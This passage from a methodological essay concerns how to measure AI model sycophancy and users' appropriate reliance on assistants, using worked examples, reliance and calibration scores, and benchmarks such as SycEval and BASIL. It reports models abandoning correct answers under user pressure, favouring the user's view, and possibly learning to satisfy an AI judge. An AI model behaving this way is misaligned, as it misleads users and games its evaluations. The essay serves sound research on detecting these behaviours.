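Multiple-choice questions also miss some of the ways an assistant can agree. Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline assistant, for example, favoured arguments for the user's leaning, which an assistant can do without choosing an option or saying anything false. Similarly, the chatbot Batista and Griffiths used would get full marks on a test that marked each item of evidence as true or false.

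The stakes also differ, and it is hard to predict how that would affect the results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people's preference for the more agreeable answer was larger in high-stakes conversations than in low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 versus 7.8 percentage points), but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5 points).

When a user argues back in a conversation, her arguments can change how accurate the assistant is, as a simulated user's did with Naveed and Fain's most sycophantic version. Agreement and accuracy can't stay independent if the assistant gives up correct answers to agree. Scripted answers prevent this, but they also prevent the assistant from persuading a user by responding to her doubts, finding the flaw in her reasoning or phrasing a correction so that she will accept it. The trial may therefore underestimate both the harm an agreeable assistant can do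 and the trust a candid one can win.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by picking the assistant's answer at random and letting a language model argue for it freely. Jones and colleagues did this in their study of whether people learn from a chatbot's mistakes, but kept agreement the same for everyone. Varying it would be a simple extension. The main difficulty is that the model would probably write more convincing explanations for correct answers than for wrong ones. To account for this, the researchers could ask people who haven't answered the question to rate how convincing each explanation is, then compare answers whose explanations were rated equally convincing.

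## Measures of trust that can be checked against correctness

Suppose a user answers 100 two-option questions and gets 60 right. She then consults two assistants, one agreeable and one critical, and each gets 70 right.

| | Agreeable assistant | Critical assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 60 questions she got right | 50 | 35 |
| Right on the 40 questions she got wrong | 20 | 35 |
| Agrees with her | 70 times | 40 times |
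| Her score if she always follows it | 70 | 70 |
| Her score if she always picks the better answer | 80 | 95 |

If she could always tell whose answer was better, she would get 80 questions right with the agreeable assistant and 95 with the critical one. The agreeable assistant repeats 20 of her mistakes and the critical one repeats 5, and on those questions she has no right answer to choose.

The two assistants are equally accurate, so an accuracy test can't distinguish them, and users might well favour the agreeable one in a survey. To judge whether the user trusts them appropriately, researchers need to know what she thought at first, what each assistant answered, what she did next and what the correct answer was.

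### Reliance scores and the mistakes they leave out

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two scores for experiments in which people answer, see an AI's answer and then answer again:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers she corrects after correct advice / all her wrong answers that met correct advice

relative self-reliance = right answers she keeps despite wrong advice / all her right answers that met wrong advice

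Someone who follows all advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who ignores it all scores the reverse. To score highly on both, a person has to be able to tell good advice from bad.

Both scores count only questions on which the AI disagrees with the person's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues left out agreements because when the AI confirms an answer, nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on herself. Including agreements can badly distort the results. Suppose the user ignores both assistants and keeps all her first answers. Her final answers would match 50 of the agreeable assistant's 70 correct answers (71%) but only 35 of the critical assistant's 70 (50%). She would seem to rely more on the agreeable assistant, although she relied on neither.

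But without these questions, the scores don't count the 20 mistakes the agreeable assistant confirms or the 5 the critical one confirms. Suppose she adopts 80% of the correct advice that contradicts her and resists 60% of the wrong advice that does, whichever assistant she uses. She then gets 72 answers right with the agreeable assistant (50 + 16 + 6) and 78 with the critical one (35 + 28 + 15), although her reliance scores are identical. Even perfect scores would leave her with 20 wrong answers with the agreeable assistant and 5 with the critical one.

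In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten took Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that does cover agreement. If the AI confirms a person's mistake and the person keeps it, the scheme classes this as "detrimental reliance". That label assumes the AI's advice made a difference, but the person might have kept the same wrong answer without it.

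Changes in her confidence on those questions are more informative. Some increase is justified, because her chance of being right starts at 60% and rises to 71% (50 in 70) when the agreeable assistant agrees with her, or 88% (35 in 40) when the critical one does. Her confidence should therefore rise by about 11 points on average in the first case and about 28 in the second. She can't know which agreements are mistaken, so the fair standard is the average over all of an assistant's agreements.

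Studies should also record how much people check an AI's answers. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less.

### Calibration across questions and systems

To compare trust with accuracy, researchers need to measure both on the same scale. The simplest way is to ask the user to estimate the probability that each of the assistant's answers is correct. Suppose she gives these estimates for the agreeable assistant.

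| | Questions | Share it got right | Her average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It agreed with her | 70 | 71% | 85% |
| It disagreed with her | 30 | 67% | 35% |
| All questions | 100 | 70% | 70% |

She overestimates the assistant's accuracy by 14 points when it agrees with her and underestimates it by 32 when it disagrees. Over all 100 questions, the two errors cancel out, so her trust seems perfectly calibrated. Weighting the size of the error in each group by its number of questions gives an average error of 19 points. Studies of sycophancy should therefore report calibration separately for agreement and disagreement.

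An average can also hide what Lee and See call poor resolution. If three assistants are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time and a user estimates their accuracy at 70%, 75% and 80%, her average estimate is correct. But her estimates for the least and most accurate assistants differ by only 10 points, while their actual accuracy differs by 30.

Good calibration isn't enough to make advice useful. A user who gives every answer from a 70% accurate assistant a 70% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, but she can't tell which answers to reject.

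### Relying too much and relying at the wrong times

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two ways of using advice badly. A person can follow it too often or too rarely, and she can follow it on the wrong questions. They define her level of reliance as

P(she chooses the AI's answer | it differs from her own).

They then compare her score with two others. The baseline is the score she would get by always following either the AI or her own judgment, whichever is more accurate overall. The benchmark is the score an ideally rational person would get by using all the information available to choose between the two answers on each question.

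The critical assistant contradicts the user 60 times and is right in 35 of these cases, so ideally she would follow it 35 times. The user who adopts 80% of correct advice and resists 60% of wrong advice follows it 38 times. The best possible score for following it 38 times is 92, because three of those times she must give up a right answer. She therefore loses 3 points by relying on it too much. She loses another 14 by following it on the wrong questions, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

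| | Agreeable assistant | Critical assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 80 | 95 |
| Lost by following too often | 0 | 3 |
| Lost by following on the wrong questions | 8 | 14 |
| Her score | 72 | 78 |
| Baseline | 70 | 70 |

She makes fewer harmful errors with the agreeable assistant but still gets a worse score, because she has less to gain from it. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is 10 points for the agreeable assistant and 25 for the critical one. The gap is also a useful measure of sycophancy. It is zero for an assistant that always agrees with her, and by this standard she could never misuse that assistant's advice, because she would never have to choose between its answer and her own.

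The benchmark of 95 is correct only if the questions contain enough clues for an ideal reasoner to spot every error. That may be roughly true of a lease but is less likely for a difficult diagnosis. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate an upper and a lower limit for the benchmark.

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admissions test with help from an AI. The researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. A later reanalysis found that people did follow it somewhat more often than they should have, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. Advice to trust the AI less in general would hardly have helped them, and the same could be true of general warnings about flattery.

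A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise without people getting better at telling good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised such a score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people were no better at telling good advice from bad. They correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

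### Ratings and behaviour

Ratings of trust are easy to collect and partly predict what people will do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI system more also followed its recommendations more often (a correlation of 0.43), but their self-reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they did so. People who looked at the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less, so a low rating may sometimes reflect careful use.

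People can also change how they use an AI's advice without changing how much they say they trust it. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of them. Some participants also saw which words had most influenced the AI. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, seeing these words raised the rate at which they adopted the advice from 30% to 39%, while their trust ratings stayed at about 4.4 out of 7.

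People who trusted the AI more adopted more of its correct advice, but they also abandoned more right answers when its advice was wrong. They were more willing to follow the AI but no better at judging when to follow it. However, the task was very hard, and people got only about 55% right on their own, so they had little basis for judging the advice. Answering before seeing the advice may also have made them stick to their first answer, which is a drawback of any experiment that uses these scores.

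Researchers can also try to infer trust from behaviour. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 245 people judge whether 20 strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw an AI's recommendation for each stranger and got feedback after each decision. The study's model treats trust as a hidden state with three levels. Results and stakes move a person between levels, and the level affects whether she accepts the next recommendation. The model predicted people's choices better than several alternatives, including one in which people only weigh costs and benefits.

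Measuring trust by how often participants accepted a recommendation avoids asking them to describe their own trust, but it would be misleading for a sycophantic assistant. Participants saw the recommendation before answering, so anyone who already agreed with it counted as accepting it. An assistant that agreed with users more often would seem to have earned more trust even if everyone ignored it.

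Ratings and behaviour are most useful together. If a user rates an agreeable assistant higher than a less agreeable one but follows both equally when they contradict her, agreement has affected her opinion of the assistant but not yet her decisions. If she also follows the agreeable one more than the other when they are wrong, the extra trust is harming her decisions.

### Testing the assistant itself

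An assistant's developer can measure some of this without any users, by having a simulated user dispute its answers. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) did this with versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on questions about mathematics and medicine. The models changed their answers in 58.2% of cases. They moved from a wrong answer to the right one in 43.5% of cases (progressive sycophancy) and from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% (regressive sycophancy). Counting every change as a failure would therefore give a rate about four times that of the harmful changes.

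Fanous and colleagues also found that simple objections led to the most progressive changes, while objections that cited sources led to the most regressive ones.

The split between progressive changes (wrong to right) and regressive changes (right to wrong) depends partly on how often a model is initially right. Suppose a model switches its answer after every objection on two-option questions. If it starts with 70 of 100 right, it makes 30 progressive changes and 70 regressive ones. If it starts with 20 right, it makes 80 progressive changes and 20 regressive ones, though it is just as easy to sway. Researchers can correct for this by reporting the share of right answers the model changed and the share of wrong answers it fixed.

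Knowing whether a new answer is correct doesn't show why the model changed it. A model can switch to the right answer merely because the user insisted, or to a wrong one because of a false citation that would have fooled a careful person. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, criticise SycEval for not separating justified changes of answer from giving in to the user.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, address this by varying whose opinion the model hears. They ask it for the probability of some outcome three times: with no opinion attached, with the opinion of a named third party, and with the same opinion stated as the user's own. Since anyone's opinion can be evidence, they count only the further shift that occurs when the opinion is the user's. They measure it in log odds:

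shift = log(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − log(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)),

where *p*₁ is the model's probability when the user holds the opinion and *p*₀ its probability when the third party does.

Six models predicted how conversations would end, judged whether actions were moral and judged whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. All six shifted further for the user. With the simplest way of asking, the average shift ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which would move a probability of 50% to 52%, to 1.16 for a very small Llama model, which would move it to 76%.

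A second measure tests whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another. Atwell and colleagues ask the model how likely the outcome is before it sees a piece of evidence, and how likely that evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the model should reach and compare it with the one the model states. Sycophancy usually increased a model's error if the model had already overreacted to the evidence. It usually reduced the error if the model had underreacted, but only because the user's opinion happened to push the model in the right direction.

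Neither measure requires a known right answer, which is a major advantage. But a consistent model can still be wrong, and the comparison with a third party assumes that the user knows no more than a stranger. The tenant has her lease in front of her, so an assistant might reasonably give her reading more weight than her neighbour's. Some of the shift that BASIL counts as sycophancy could therefore be justified.

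### Why a test shouldn't reward disagreement alone

The easiest way to do well on a test that penalises agreement is to contradict everyone. In the 100-question example, an assistant that always disagreed would never confirm a mistake, but it would get only 40 answers right. A better test also checks how the assistant responds when the user is right.

| | Confirms her right answers | Corrects her wrong answers | Average |
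|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable assistant | 83% | 50% | 67% |
| Critical assistant | 58% | 88% | 73% |
| Always agrees | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always disagrees | 0% | 100% | 50% |

An assistant can't raise this average by agreeing or disagreeing automatically. By contrast, a test that counts only regressive changes, as *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does with SycEval, would give a perfect score to a model that never changed its answers. Researchers should report progressive changes as well.

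Pulipaka and colleagues found that reducing sycophancy can also make models worse at acknowledging what users are going through. They ran eight recent models through conversations in which a simulated user pressed for agreement or shared something personal. An AI judge scored whether each model held to the evidence and, separately, whether it acknowledged the user's situation. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures on evidence from 64.4% to 7.4%, but raised its failures to acknowledge the user properly from 5.5% to 41.8%. All eight models failed less often on evidence and more often on acknowledgement, though for three of them the increase in acknowledgement failures could be due to chance.

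With or without the instruction, every model changed its position when the user supplied good new evidence, so the instruction didn't make them stubborn. Its drawback was also largely avoidable. In the four models the researchers tested further, another prompt that asked for warmth as well as accuracy cut failures on evidence by roughly half or more without making the models colder. The researchers wrote that prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, so it might do less well on another test.

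They advise against using their scores to train models, because a model would learn to satisfy the judge instead of the user. A single test is also a weak guide to the rest of a model's behaviour. *PARROT* (2025) describes Syco-bench, a benchmark with separate tests for behaviours such as taking the user's side in a dispute and going along with delusions. Models' results on different tests were only weakly correlated (below 0.3).

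### When no answer is agreed

When a woman asks an assistant whether she treated her sister fairly, no answer key exists, but researchers can still check whether the verdict depends on who is asking. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 pairs of stories that told the same conflict from opposite sides. Their baseline assistant told both parties that they weren't in the wrong in 24.6% of pairs, compared with 19.4% for the objective version and 62.7% for the most sycophantic one. The ideal figure isn't necessarily zero, because sometimes neither party is at fault. An assistant could also reach zero by blaming everyone, so the researchers would need to count those cases too.

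Consistent advice can still be bad, so researchers also need a substitute for a right answer, such as the opinion of outside judges. These judges have no stake in the quarrel, but they should ideally read the sister's account as well as the woman's, or they will miss whatever the woman left out. Judges also disagree with one another. When Pulipaka and colleagues had people score conversations for sycophancy, the scorers agreed only moderately, at 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Where judges split evenly, a researcher can't fairly mark either verdict wrong, but can still fault an assistant for telling the woman she was clearly right.

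Researchers could also use later regret as a substitute, by asking the woman after three months whether she wishes she had acted differently. This gives events time to unfold, but even a wise apology can fail, and she may then regret it. Researchers should therefore compare average regret between people randomly assigned to different assistants. Even that comparison could favour the wrong assistant, because a woman who still blames her sister may regret nothing.

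Hearing the other side might correct for this. The woman would rate the advice, read her sister's account, and then rate the advice again. Suppose endorsement of a sycophantic assistant's advice falls from 85% of users to 50% after they read the other account, while endorsement of a candid assistant's advice falls only from 65% to 60%. Much of the sycophantic assistant's approval would then have depended on users not knowing the other side. The test is quick, and it leaves the final judgment to the person who asked for advice. Its main weakness is that a persuasive but misleading account could turn people against good advice. To find out how often this happens, researchers could include quarrels in which judges who had read both accounts sided with the user. Good advice should keep most of its support in these cases.

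Researchers could also ask the sister, without telling her which assistant the woman had used. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people intended to repair a relationship, but the sister can say whether the woman actually called and whether the apology seemed sincere. Her answers would reveal harms that the woman's own ratings miss. But they can't be the only standard, because what is good for one person may be bad for the other. If an assistant helps someone leave an abusive partner, the partner's displeasure doesn't show that the advice was bad.

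These substitutes could be tested on questions with known answers. Researchers could give tenants right or wrong advice about model leases, then collect outside judges' opinions of the advice and the tenants' verdicts after reading the landlord's argument. Comparing both with a lawyer's reading of the leases would show which measure better identified the correct advice. If the tenants' verdicts identified it 85% of the time and the judges' opinions only 65%, the tenants' verdicts would deserve more weight. A measure that failed this test would be hard to defend elsewhere, though passing it would not guarantee that the measure works for quarrels between sisters.
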